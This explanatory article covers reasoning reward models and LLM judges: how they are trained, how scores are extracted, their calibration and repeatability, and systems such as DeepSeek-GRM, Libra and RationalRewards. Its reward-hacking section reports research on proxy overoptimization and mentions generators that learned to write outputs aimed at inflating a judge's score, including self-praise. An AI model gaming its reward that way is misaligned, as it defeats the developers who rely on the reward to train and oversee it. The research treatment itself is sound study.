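# Reward models that reason before giving a graded score: training, use and reward hacking

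## What a reward model is and why some now write out their reasoning

A reward model is a machine-learning model that assesses another model's outputs to provide the reward for reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, receives a number for it, and is updated to get higher numbers. The model being trained, which may produce text, images or video, is called the generator, though research papers often call it the policy. Early reward models for language returned only a number. Many newer ones, called reasoning judges, are language models that write an assessment, sometimes several pages long, before giving a score or a verdict.

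The practice grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect people's preferences between answers and fit a reward model to them. Finally, the generator answers many prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a learning algorithm adjusts the generator's weights. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, describes labelers ranking four to nine answers to the same prompt, which speeds up collection because one ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model replaces the labelers and the rest stays much the same.

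### The scalar reward model

A scalar reward model is a language model whose last layer, which predicts the next word, has been replaced with a small linear layer. The new layer turns the model's final internal state into one number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and an answer y.

The training data contain no such numbers, only pairs in which somebody preferred one answer, y₊, and rejected the other, y₋. The bridge is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden strength and that the chance of one beating another depends only on the gap between them:

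P(y₊ beats y₋) = σ(r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ squeezes any gap into a probability between 0 and 1. The Bradley-Terry loss, which training tries to make small, is the negative logarithm of that probability:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋))

The loss is small when the model scores the preferred answer well above the rejected one, and large when it ranks them the wrong way round. If the scores are equal, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls to 0.13 if the preferred answer leads by two points and rises to 2.13 if it trails by two points.

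Only the difference between scores matters because, as Lambert notes, adding the same constant to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged. If one answer scores 3 and another answer to the same prompt scores 2, people would probably prefer the first about 73% of the time. A score of 3 on its own does not show whether an answer is good or poor.

The bare number has other drawbacks, according to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026). Nobody can see why an answer got its score, the new last layer can distort what the language model learned earlier and so make it worse on unfamiliar material, and the model's ability to write goes unused. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that a scalar model gives the same answer the same score every time, so running it again doesn't improve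 the estimate.

### Judgments in the form of text

A generative reward model keeps the language model's normal text output. It receives instructions, the user's request and one or more candidate answers, and writes out its judgment. Training can use the ordinary objective of next-word prediction. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the loss as −log π(w = l | s), where s is the whole input, l is the label people chose ("A" or "B"), and π is the probability the model gives to that label. An off-the-shelf language model can also judge answers with no extra training, an approach called LLM-as-a-judge. In the prompt from MT-Bench, an early chat evaluation, the model is told to give a short explanation, not to favour an answer for its length or position, and to end with a verdict of A, B or C, where C means a tie.

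Three design choices often get mixed up at this point.

Reward models differ in whether they reason before giving a verdict, and a generative reward model may or may not do so. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned judges from the same family of open models, Qwen3, some to give a score immediately and others to write out their reasoning first.

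A judge can also score one output on its own (pointwise) or decide which of two is better (pairwise). Scalar reward models cause some confusion because developers train them on pairs but use them pointwise.

Then there is the scale of the verdict, which may be graded or binary. GenRM, a checker for mathematics that Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, describe, works through a solution step by step and ends on a yes or a no. Other judges pick a number from a scale. (A developer can also read a continuous score out of a yes-or-no judge, from the probability it gives to "yes".)

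The choices combine freely:

| Judge | Writes reasoning first? | What it looks at | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry scalar model | No | One answer | Any real number |
| Non-reasoning judge of Liu, Yu and colleagues | No | One answer | Whole number, 0 to 9 |
| Reasoning judge of Liu, Yu and colleagues | Yes | One answer | Whole number, 0 to 9 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, from Liu, Wang and colleagues | Yes | One or several answers | Whole number, 1 to 10, for each |
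| MT-Bench judge | Yes, briefly | Two answers | A, B or tie |
| GenRM | Yes | One solution | Yes or no |

### Why open-ended tasks created the demand

Some tasks don't need a reward model, because a program can compare a mathematical answer with the known solution or run code against tests. Reinforcement learning on such verifiable rewards has produced much of the recent progress in reasoning. But a short story or a piece of advice has no answer key. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 56.4% of real use of language models is open-ended in this sense. Human graders cannot supply the scores during training, because the generator keeps producing new outputs. The longest runs by Liu, Yu and colleagues lasted 1,200 steps and required more than a million judgments.

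A language model is a plausible substitute because judging tends to be easier than writing. Motwani and colleagues say a model has a generation-verification gap if, for some N, the output it picks as the best of N attempts is better on average than a single output. They tested Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on short fiction, having each model compare its own stories in pairs and choose the one with the most wins. The chosen stories beat single attempts more than half the time from N = 2 onwards, and the margin grew with N and was larger for the bigger model. Another language model, GPT-5.2, judged the chosen stories against the single attempts, so the result shows that small models can pick stories that a stronger model rates as better. The test did not measure whether readers like them.

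Open-ended tasks created a demand for graded scores because most attempts at them are neither right nor wrong. If a judge passes every attempt, the usual training algorithm has nothing to learn from.

### From scores to learning: GRPO

That algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics. One round goes as follows.

1. The generator writes a group of G outputs for the same prompt. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question; Liu, Yu and colleagues used 8.
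2. The reward model scores each of them, giving rewards r₁ to r_G.
3. The algorithm turns each reward into an advantage, which is how far the output lies above or below its group's average, in units of the group's standard deviation:

   Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

4. The algorithm then makes every token (a word or piece of a word) in outputs with a positive advantage more likely, and every token in outputs with a negative advantage less likely.

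Suppose four stories score 4, 6, 6 and 8. The mean is 6 and the standard deviation is about 1.41, so the advantages are about −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Training then makes the generator more likely to produce the last story and less likely to produce the first. If a pass-or-fail judge had passed all four, the rewards would be equal, so every advantage would be zero and the generator would learn nothing from these stories.

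If the scores were instead 5.9, 6.0, 6.0 and 6.1, the advantages would be exactly the same as before. Dividing by the standard deviation makes small differences count as much as large ones, which helps when the differences are real but does harm when they are noise in the judge's scores. Motwani and colleagues use a variant called Dr. GRPO, which omits this division.

Step 4 has two brakes. For each token the algorithm computes the ratio ρ of its new probability to its probability when the generator wrote the output, and maximizes

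min(ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

averaged over tokens and outputs. The clip function holds ρ within a small margin ε of 1, so a token earns no further credit once its probability has moved that far in the favoured direction. The other brake is a penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how far the generator's probabilities have drifted from those of a fixed reference model, usually its own starting point. Some teams leave this penalty out. GRPO's predecessor, PPO, needed a second network, typically about as large as the generator, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the group average instead, and the saving in memory is a large part of its appeal.

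Comparing every pair of outputs in a group takes more judgments than scoring each output separately. Eight outputs need 28 comparisons but only eight pointwise scores, which is why Liu, Yu and colleagues mainly used pointwise scores. Motwani and colleagues instead compare the outputs in pairs and use each output's win rate as its reward. They argue that comparing two stories is easier than grading one, and that a target that changes with the generator is harder to exploit.

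### Reward hacking

Every reward model is a proxy for something its developers want but cannot measure directly. Reward hacking means raising the reward by exploiting flaws in the proxy, without achieving what the developers wanted.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal treatment of reward hacking. It calls a proxy hackable if the proxy ranks one behaviour above another while the true reward ranks them the other way round. Its example is a cleaning robot whose owner values three rooms equally. If the robot earns reward only for the attic, then cleaning the attic alone (proxy 1, true value 1) beats cleaning the bedroom and kitchen (proxy 0, true value 2). If it earns reward for the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal exists, even though the proxy still ignores the kitchen. Such unhackable proxies are rare. If the robot may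 also randomize its behaviour in any way, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all behaviours exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every behaviour.

By that standard, practically every learned reward model is hackable, so the definition doesn't help distinguish usable models from useless ones. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a more practical test. It starts from a base policy, which is an ordinary way of behaving, such as typical human driving. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under this policy, and hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy results in a lower true reward than the base policy achieves.

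The standard account of how this happens in language models comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements the team needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. This gold-standard model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then optimized a generator against each proxy while tracking the gold-standard model's score. They did this with both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, in which the generator writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is kept.

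The proxy score kept rising. The gold score rose with it for a while, peaked, and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting generator, two formulas fit the gold score R well:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Roughly, α is the real improvement per unit of distance, and β is how quickly exploitation reduces it. Under the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they went on to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more preference data improved the gold scores. In their setup, a KL penalty did not improve them and acted like stopping the training early, although they warn that this finding may depend on their settings.

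If a proxy were the true reward plus well-behaved random noise, optimizing it would yield less true reward than the proxy predicted, but the true reward would never fall. A fall in true reward after the peak therefore points to something worse than ordinary noise, such as kinds of output that the proxy systematically overrates and that the generator produces only under strong optimization.

These were scalar models of the GPT-3 generation, and the coefficients are specific to them, but the experimental design is still in use. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, reused it with a 70-billion-parameter gold model to study how far a developer can optimize against a proxy trained on a given amount of preference data. They found that the attainable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy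 and K is the permitted KL divergence. The safe KL divergence therefore grows only with the logarithm of the data. Doubling the comparisons raises it by about 0.7, whether a developer starts from a thousand or a million.

### Why a written rationale might help

During training, the generator produces text less and less like the text its reward model learned from. Pan and colleagues stress that the reward model then has to extrapolate, and that its scores can change a lot with minor rewording. A judge that first lists the prompt's requirements and then checks the answer against each one might be less swayed by tone or polish. A developer can also sample several rationales for one answer and combine the scores. People can read the rationales too, so they might notice what the judge is rewarding.

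A judge that writes out its reasoning can still give a wrong score. It writes its rationale after reading the output, so the output can influence the rationale, for instance by including praise of itself. The final score also need not follow from the rationale. Liu, Xu and colleagues point out that if a judge's list of criteria omits something important, the feedback can be fluent and the reward still wrong. Liu, Yu and colleagues had to add a rule and formatting guardrails to their judges' prompt because generators in preliminary runs had begun to write outputs aimed at raising the score.

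Tests on fixed sets of answers give conflicting results and don't settle whether generative reward models are better than the established kind. Lambert reports that generative models tend to trail on reward-model benchmarks, while Liu, Xu and colleagues find them typically ahead in some reasoning tasks when both kinds start from the same base model. Wang and colleagues trained one of each kind from the same 3-billion-parameter model and the same preference data. The generative one was clearly better at ranking answers, but most of its lead disappeared when they used the probabilities of its verdicts as rewards in training. In contrast, Liu, Yu and colleagues found that after fine-tuning, their reasoning and non-reasoning judges differed much less in how well they agreed with the gold-standard judge, but the generators trained against them turned out very differently.

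## How a written judgment becomes a continuous score

A reasoning judge usually ends its assessment with a short verdict, such as a whole number from 1 to 10. Two outputs of different quality often get the same number. Because the judge is a language model, it assigns a probability to every possible next token before a decoding rule picks one. A developer can take the score from the finished text or from those probabilities.

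### Four ways to get a number

The simplest method is to request a score in a fixed format and parse it from the output with a short program. If the decoder always picks the most likely token, the parsed score is the most likely score. If the decoder samples, the score can change from run to run.

The expected score uses all the probabilities. At the position where the score belongs, the developer reads the probability p(k) of each score k on the scale, rescales these probabilities so that they add up to 1, and computes

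expected score = Σ k · p(k)

Suppose a judge reads two stories and its probabilities are as follows.

| | p(6) | p(7) | p(8) | Most likely score | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story A | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 7 | 7.1 |
| Story B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 7 | 7.3 |

For story A the sum is 6 × 0.2 + 7 × 0.5 + 8 × 0.3 = 7.1, and for story B it is 6 × 0.1 + 7 × 0.5 + 8 × 0.4 = 7.3. Parsing gives a tie at 7, while the expected scores put B slightly ahead.

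The developer first has to find the position in the judge's output where the score appears. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, look for the score in the format that the prompt requested. If they don't find it, they use the last position where score tokens make up more than half of the probability, and if there is no such position, they assign the lowest score. The method also needs token probabilities, which commercial services may limit. OpenAI's interface gave them only the 20 most likely tokens, which left out 10 to 12% of the probability on a scale of 1 to 99 when the judge answered without reasoning.

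A third method is to ask the judge whether the output is good and use the probability of the token "yes" as the score. RewardDance, a reward model for images and video, works this way.

Finally, a developer can sample several judgments and average the parsed scores, which doesn't require access to probabilities. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) describes an early version, G-Eval, that sampled GPT-4 20 times for each rating. However, detecting small differences this way takes many samples. With one sampled score per story in the example above, B beats A 38% of the time, A beats B 23% of the time, and the rest are ties. With eight samples per story, the averages are still in the wrong order about one time in five. Reducing the standard error of the difference to half of the 0.2-point gap would take about 90 samples per story.

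### Expected scores against parsed scores

Wang, Zhang and Choi tested whether these slight leanings are informative. Their judges, all from 2024, were GPT-4o and three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Prometheus-2-7B, the last of which was trained specifically for judging). They tested the judges on two sets of answer pairs with known preferences. One was RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 pairs in four categories (Chat, Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning). The other was a set of 1,132 pairs from MT-Bench on which the human raters were unanimous. A method earned one point for ranking a pair correctly and half a point for a tie.

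Wang, Zhang and Choi tested each judge in three formats: scoring each answer separately from 1 to 9, scoring both answers in one prompt, and naming the better answer without scoring either. In each format, the judge gave verdicts with and without a brief explanation first. The expected value beat the most likely verdict in 92 of the 120 combinations of judge, format, prompt and test set.

The table gives the percentage of RewardBench pairs that each judge ranked correctly when it scored the answers separately.

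| Judge | Reasoning, most likely score | Reasoning, expected score | No reasoning, most likely score | No reasoning, expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1 | 87.4 | 84.0 | 88.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6 | 72.7 | 72.2 | 79.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 60.4 | 63.8 | 62.7 | 72.1 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.3 | 64.6 | 66.0 | 75.2 |

Using the expected score instead of the most likely score improves accuracy mostly by breaking ties. Without reasoning, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17% of the RewardBench pairs and Llama's on 35%. On those tied pairs, the expected score was right 72% of the time for GPT-4o and 69% for Llama. On the remaining pairs, the two methods were about equally accurate. Ties also remove part of GRPO's training signal.

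Using a finer scale did not eliminate ties. When Wang, Zhang and Choi widened the scale from 9 points to 99, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 20% of pairs, slightly more than before, and Llama's still tied on 24%. Language models tend to favour round numbers. On the 99-point scale, GPT-4o gave a typical multiple of five a probability of 0.036 and the numbers next to it 0.002.

The mean also ignores the shape of the distribution. An answer that the judge rates 7 with certainty has the same expected score as one that it rates 5 or 9 with equal probability. A risk-averse variant, which subtracts a measure of the downside spread, did slightly better than the mean (88.4% against 88.0% for GPT-4o, and 79.9% against 79.3% for Llama).

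### Sharpening

In the same experiment, judges did better without reasoning in 30 of the 40 cases where they scored one or two answers and the developer used the mean. The three smaller judges account for 24 of those 30 cases. GPT-4o did better without reasoning in six of its ten cases, by small margins.

Wang, Zhang and Choi attribute this to sharpening. Before a judge writes anything, its probabilities reflect the various assessments it might give. Once it has written one line of reasoning, it predicts the score that fits that reasoning, so its uncertainty shrinks. When GPT-4o scored RewardBench answers separately, the standard deviation of its score distribution was about 0.8 points on the nine-point scale without reasoning and 0.3 with it. Llama's fell from about 0.8 to 0.5.

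A standard identity from probability theory shows where the uncertainty goes:

total variance = average variance within one rationale + variance between the expected scores of different rationales

The probabilities at the score position show only the variance within the one rationale the judge wrote. Suppose that for story A in the example above, 20% of the judge's possible rationales make a score of 6 certain, 50% make a 7 certain and 30% make an 8 certain. The average over all rationales is still 7.1, but each rationale gives an expected score of exactly 6, 7 or 8, which is no finer than the parsed score. To recover the 7.1, a developer has to sample many rationales and average their scores.

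A judge's score distribution should narrow when its reasoning uncovers a real mistake in the answer. But the judges also seem to have lost useful information. Removing the reasoning raised RewardBench accuracy by an average of 6.5 percentage points when the developer used the expected score, but by only 1.4 points with the most likely score. If the brief explanations had only led the judges to worse conclusions, the two gains should have been similar.

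This evidence covers only short explanations, which is what the prompts asked for. Each judge wrote only its most likely explanation, and the experiment did not average over several. None of the judges had a mode trained for long reasoning.

### Why another study found that reasoning helps

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*. They tested Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, which can answer in a normal mode or in a "thinking" mode that first produces a long chain of reasoning. The models chose the better of two answers from RewardBench and judged each pair in both orders.

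For the 4-billion-parameter model, thinking raised accuracy from 77.1% to 96.1% in the Reasoning category and from 60.1% to 78.8% in Chat Hard. The gains were small in ordinary Chat (95.1% to 96.1%) and in Safety (84.2% to 87.7%), where a written rubric without thinking reached 95.3%. Thinking took about 1.5 to 2.5 times as much computation as the normal mode. Putting seven worked examples in the prompt took far more computation and helped less, and combining several ordinary verdicts hardly helped. The thinking judge was also harder to mislead. When the team padded the worse answer with extra words, the consistency score was 83.5% with thinking and 73.9% in the normal mode.

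The result held in other languages. On a random 20% of a multilingual version of RewardBench, thinking raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average from 75.57% to 84.45%. The average rose in all 23 language varieties, by 5 points in simplified Chinese to 13 in Persian. The gain was again concentrated in certain categories, with Reasoning rising by 20 points and Chat Hard by 11, while ordinary Chat stayed level.

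Model size, training and the format of the verdict could each explain the disagreement with Wang, Zhang and Choi.

Size is the weakest of these explanations. The Qwen3 judges are smaller than all the open models that Wang, Zhang and Choi used, so if reasoning generally harmed small judges, it should have harmed these. Judging at all does seem to require a minimum size, since the 0.6-billion-parameter model scored below 50% in Chat Hard and Safety in both modes.

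The format explains much more of the difference between the two studies. Jayarao and colleagues only had their judges name a winner, and the two studies largely agree when judges do that. Wang, Zhang and Choi's three small judges named the winner more accurately with reasoning in 12 of 15 cases. Llama, for example, reached 74.2% on RewardBench with reasoning and 68.6% without, but GPT-4o mostly did better without reasoning.

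Reasoning helped the small judges in the earlier experiment when they had to pick a winner directly, but seeing both answers at once does not explain this. When the judges scored both answers in one prompt, they did better without reasoning in 15 of 20 cases, the same number as when they scored the answers separately. Wang, Zhang and Choi suggest that scoring each answer already serves as an intermediate step, which makes a written explanation less necessary.

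In the Qwen3 tests, the method of reading the verdict also favoured reasoning. Jayarao and colleagues took the verdict from the text and ignored the probabilities, so the normal mode could not benefit from the information that sharpening destroys. The normal mode also seems to have included some reasoning, because writing its output took 14 to 28% as much computation as writing the thinking mode's output, far too much for a bare "A" or "B". The tests probably compared a short answer that included some explanation with a long one.

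Training could explain the size of the gains, though neither study isolates its effect. In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that open models typically learn to reason on problems with checkable answers. They tested Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters with and without reasoning on three benchmarks, again asking for the better of two answers. Reasoning helped most clearly in mathematics and coding. It helped little on safety and knowledge questions, and sometimes made the judges worse by bringing in irrelevant considerations. This pattern is consistent with the models applying a skill they had learned from solving problems. Larger models also had less to gain from choosing the better mode for each case, because they were already more accurate without reasoning.

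The two findings are compatible. Long, trained reasoning helps a judge pick a winner when there is something to check, while a brief explanation can make a judge's grades less precise. Neither study tested a judge with trained reasoning that gives pointwise scores, using the expected score in both modes, although this combination matters most for training on open-ended tasks. Developers can also train the expected score directly, with losses designed for the purpose, instead of relying on an off-the-shelf model's probabilities.

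### Repeatability

A judge that answers without reasoning gives the same expected score for the same input, apart from small numerical differences, because nothing is sampled. When a reasoning judge samples its rationale, the expected score varies from run to run because each rationale leads to different score probabilities. A score such as 7.13 can therefore make the judge seem much more precise than it is.

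Parsed scores often change when a judge rates the same answer again. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 judges rate the answers to 5,000 prompts ten times each. The most consistent judges gave their most frequent score 70 to 80% of the time, and some gave it only 40 to 50% of the time. Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three larger judges three times on the same MT-Bench conversations. The most reliable, a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters, picked the same winner in all three runs in 61.3% of cases.

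This kind of variation can mislead an optimization process that relies on the scores. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) describes a system that transcribes a table and repeatedly revises the transcription, with a judge scoring each version. The researchers rescored 312 versions of 39 tables three times. All three scores agreed for 68.6% of the versions, and the gap between the highest and lowest averaged only 2.6 points, although one gap reached 25. Yet only 41% of the tables had the same set of top-scoring versions in all three rounds. Versions of the same table were often so close in quality that a little noise changed which one scored highest.

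Switching off sampling makes the scores repeatable but not more accurate. When Haldar and Hockenmaier had judges check summaries for factual errors, Qwen3 scored 79.4% on average in a single run, 79.2% without sampling and 80.6% with a majority vote over three runs. The other two judges showed the same pattern, with majority votes gaining two to three points. Averaging can also make a cheaper judge competitive. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026), averaging eight scores from a small model gave 79.2% accuracy. Adding explicit criteria to the prompt raised this to 81.5%, which matched the full-size model's eight-score average at about a quarter of the cost.

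### Calibration

Fine gradation is also different from calibration. A judge's scores are calibrated if they match the quality they appear to indicate, for instance if the answers it scores 8 are about as good as those that people score 8. When the judge states preferences instead, calibration means that its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident.

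Expected scores improve the calibration of preferences. Wang, Zhang and Choi measured the squared error between each judge's confidence that one answer was better and the share of human raters who agreed. For GPT-4o on MT-Bench without reasoning, the error was 0.145 with the most likely score and 0.097 with the expected score. With reasoning, the judge ranked answers slightly more accurately but was overconfident when wrong, and its error with the expected score rose to 0.115.

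The scores themselves are harder to calibrate. Girrbach and colleagues found that judges tend to give scores near the top of the scale. On a scale of 1 to 10, strong judges' scores averaged between 7 and 8 even for answers that the preference data marked as the worse of a pair. The expected score can separate answers within that narrow band, and it improved average accuracy on pairs by up to five percentage points. But it is computed from the same probabilities, which favor high scores, so it also stays near the top.

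A score can be continuous without being graded, and the probability of "yes" is the clearest example. It could take any value between 0 and 1, but in the same experiments it was mostly close to 0 or 1. It ranked pairs of answers about as well as the other methods did, but correlated considerably less well with ratings on a five-point scale. The team also trained a small linear model, called a probe, to predict quality from the judge's internal activations. The probe recovered useful information from judges whose output probabilities were poor, but training it required labelled examples.

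Averaging also does not correct a judge that is consistently wrong. For this reason, *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), which averages three scores per answer, reports a judge's agreement with itself separately from its agreement with people. An audit of essay scoring, *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), found that each judge had its own level of severity, which hardly changed when the researchers switched off sampling. The audit concluded that repeated scoring makes a biased estimate more precise without removing the bias. On three of four essay sets, even the best judge came no closer to the human scores than two trained raters came to each other.

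A judge that is equally severe on every output does little harm in GRPO, because GRPO compares each output with its group's average. But in the audit, correcting for each judge's average severity reduced the judges' errors without eliminating them. The remaining errors vary from essay to essay, so they can change which outputs in a group GRPO reinforces.

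## Where the judge's written reasoning comes from

A preference dataset usually records which output people chose but not why. That is enough to train a scalar reward model, but a reasoning judge also has to learn what to write before its verdict. Explanations from people are expensive, and few datasets include them. HelpSteer3 does include them, because its annotators gave reasons for preferring one answer to another.

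Most developers have a language model write the reasoning instead. They can ask the model to judge without telling it the right verdict, then keep or reward only the judgments that reach that verdict. Or they can tell it the verdict and ask for an explanation. Either way, the human label specifies only the verdict, and nobody checks the reasoning.

### DeepSeek-GRM and Self-Principled Critique Tuning

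Liu, Wang and colleagues trained the judge DeepSeek-GRM from the open model Gemma-2-27B. The judge first writes principles, which are criteria suited to the prompt. It then critiques the answers against them and scores each answer from 1 to 10.

A preliminary test suggested that good principles make a judge more accurate. The team had GPT-4o write principles for the Chat Hard questions in RewardBench and kept those that led to correct scores. The filtered principles raised Gemma's accuracy from 59.1% to 68.0%, while principles Gemma wrote itself raised it to 64.0%. GPT-4o improved only from 76.1% to 77.8% with the filtered principles, and not at all with its unfiltered ones. Because the filter used the correct answers to the test questions, the experiment shows how much good principles could help, but not whether a judge can find them unaided.

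The training method, Self-Principled Critique Tuning, has two stages.

1. **Rejective fine-tuning.** A model judges the same answers several times. The team discards every judgment that fails to give the preferred answer the highest score, and drops prompts on which every attempt succeeded, because they are too easy. The judge then learns to reproduce the remaining judgments by next-word prediction.
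2. **Reinforcement learning.** The judge writes new principles and critiques, and a rule gives it +1 if its scores put the right answer first and −1 if they don't. GRPO then reinforces the successful judgments.

On some prompts, the model rarely or never reached the right verdict by itself, so the team added judgments it wrote after being told the best answer. The model sometimes took shortcuts in the critiques in these judgments, especially on reasoning tasks.

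When the judge compares several answers, the rule checks only which one scored highest. Scores of 9 and 2 earn the same reward as scores of 6 and 5, so this training does not teach the judge what a 6 should mean. The rule also does not check the principles or the critique.

After training, the judge can assess the same answers many times, in a new order each time, and a program adds up the scores. With 32 judgments, an answer's total can be anything from 32 to 320, which makes ties rarer. Each judgment also has its own principles, so together they cover more criteria. Since some judgments are poor, the team trained a second reward model, the meta RM, a scalar model that reads a judgment's principles and critique and predicts whether the judgment is correct. The program then counts only the half of the judgments that the meta RM rates highest.

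The table gives accuracy in percent. The average covers four sets of results, including RewardBench and PPE Correctness, which contains tasks with checkable answers.

| Judge | RewardBench | PPE Correctness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar Bradley-Terry model, same base model | 81.7 | 66.7 | 68.6 |
| LLM-as-a-judge, same base model | 83.4 | 58.8 | 67.8 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, fine-tuning stage only | 84.5 | 59.6 | 68.8 |
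| DeepSeek-GRM, both stages | 86.0 | 59.8 | 69.9 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 judgments | 88.5 | 60.4 | 71.0 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 judgments and meta RM | 90.4 | 63.2 | 72.8 |
| GPT-4o | 86.7 | 57.6 | 71.3 |

The measured benefit of voting depends on the baseline. Voting over 32 sampled judgments scores 3.1 points higher than a single sampled judgment, which averages 67.9%, but only 1.1 points higher than a single judgment made without sampling, which averages 69.9%. The meta RM adds another 1.8 points. Even with voting and the meta RM, the judge remained behind the scalar model on checkable tasks.

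Removing the principles lowered the average from 69.9% to 67.5%, a larger drop than from skipping the fine-tuning stage (68.7%). Removing the hinted judgments from the fine-tuning data lowered the fine-tuned judge's score from 68.8% to 68.0%. Removing the unaided ones instead lowered it to 67.4%, possibly because the remaining hinted critiques contained shortcuts.

A judge can learn to reason without example judgments. *Reward Reasoning Models* describes judges that do so through reinforcement learning alone, with no written reasoning in their training data.

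### Libra: judging tasks with known answers

Rewarding correct verdicts requires knowing which verdicts are correct, but people's preferences are often debatable. Developers can avoid this problem in mathematics, as Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) showed in *Libra*. They had several models attempt problems with known answers, compared each final answer with the reference, and then removed the reference. This left a problem, an attempted solution and a reliable label for whether the solution was right.

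To train the judge, the team had DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, assess such solutions and kept the assessments with correct verdicts. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on these assessments, then trained it further with GRPO, using a reward of 1 for each correct verdict minus a penalty for excessive length.

The team tested the judge on 3,740 solutions to 204 hard problems, half of them correct. It classified 81.7% correctly, compared with 78.8% for DeepSeek-R1, 69.1% for GPT-4.1 and 66.6% for the best scalar model. A judge trained with reinforcement learning but without DeepSeek-R1's examples reached only 68.9%. The full judge accepted 473 of the 1,870 wrong solutions, a false-positive rate of 25%, but rejected only 11% of the correct ones.

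Zhou and colleagues then used the judge to label solutions without access to reference answers, and trained generators on pairs of one accepted and one rejected solution. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, a generator with 7 billion parameters improved from 39.2% to 43.3%, and one with 8 billion improved from 30.7% to 35.4%. Across seven judges, those more accurate on the test set tended to produce better generators.

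The method works only for tasks with an answer key, and the verdict is binary.

### RationalRewards: explaining a known preference

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained *RationalRewards*, a judge for generated and edited images, on about 80,000 pairs of images with human preferences but no explanations. They used a three-step method called Preference-Anchored Rationalization.

1. **Explain.** A teacher model with 32 billion parameters, Qwen3-VL-32B, receives the user's request, both images and a hint that reveals which image people preferred. It compares the images on up to four aspects: how well they follow the request, how well an edit preserves the original image, physical and visual quality, and the accuracy of any text in the image.
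2. **Filter.** The teacher then receives the explanation without the hint and has to name the preferred image. The team keeps the explanation only if the teacher names the right one. About 72% of explanations survive.
3. **Distil.** A student with 8 billion parameters learns to write the surviving explanations from the request and the images alone.

The teacher gets the hint because its unaided judgments often differ from people's. On the text-to-image part of Multimodal RewardBench 2, a benchmark of human preferences, its judgments match people's only 64.1% of the time.

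### The evidence lower bound

A formula from statistics, the evidence lower bound, motivates these steps. Let x be the request and the two images, y the human preference, and z an explanation. The student should give the observed preference a high probability, and it can arrive at that preference through many different explanations:

P(y | x) = Σ P(z | x) · P(y | x, z), summed over all explanations z

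Nobody can sum over every possible text. The bound replaces the sum with something a developer can work with, using only explanations from the teacher. With q(z | x, y) as the distribution of the explanations that the teacher writes when it knows the preference,

log P(y | x) ≥ E[log P(y | x, z)] − KL(q(z | x, y) ‖ P(z | x))

where E is the average over explanations drawn from q.

The term E[log P(y | x, z)] measures how well the teacher's explanations predict the preference. An explanation that leaves the two images equally likely contributes log 0.5, or about −0.69, while one that makes the right image 90% likely contributes log 0.9, or about −0.11. The filter raises this average by removing explanations that don't lead to the right image.

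The KL term measures how much the explanations the teacher writes when shown the answer differ from those the student would write without it. Distillation reduces this difference. Because the teacher stays fixed, this amounts to training the student with ordinary next-word prediction on the teacher's text.

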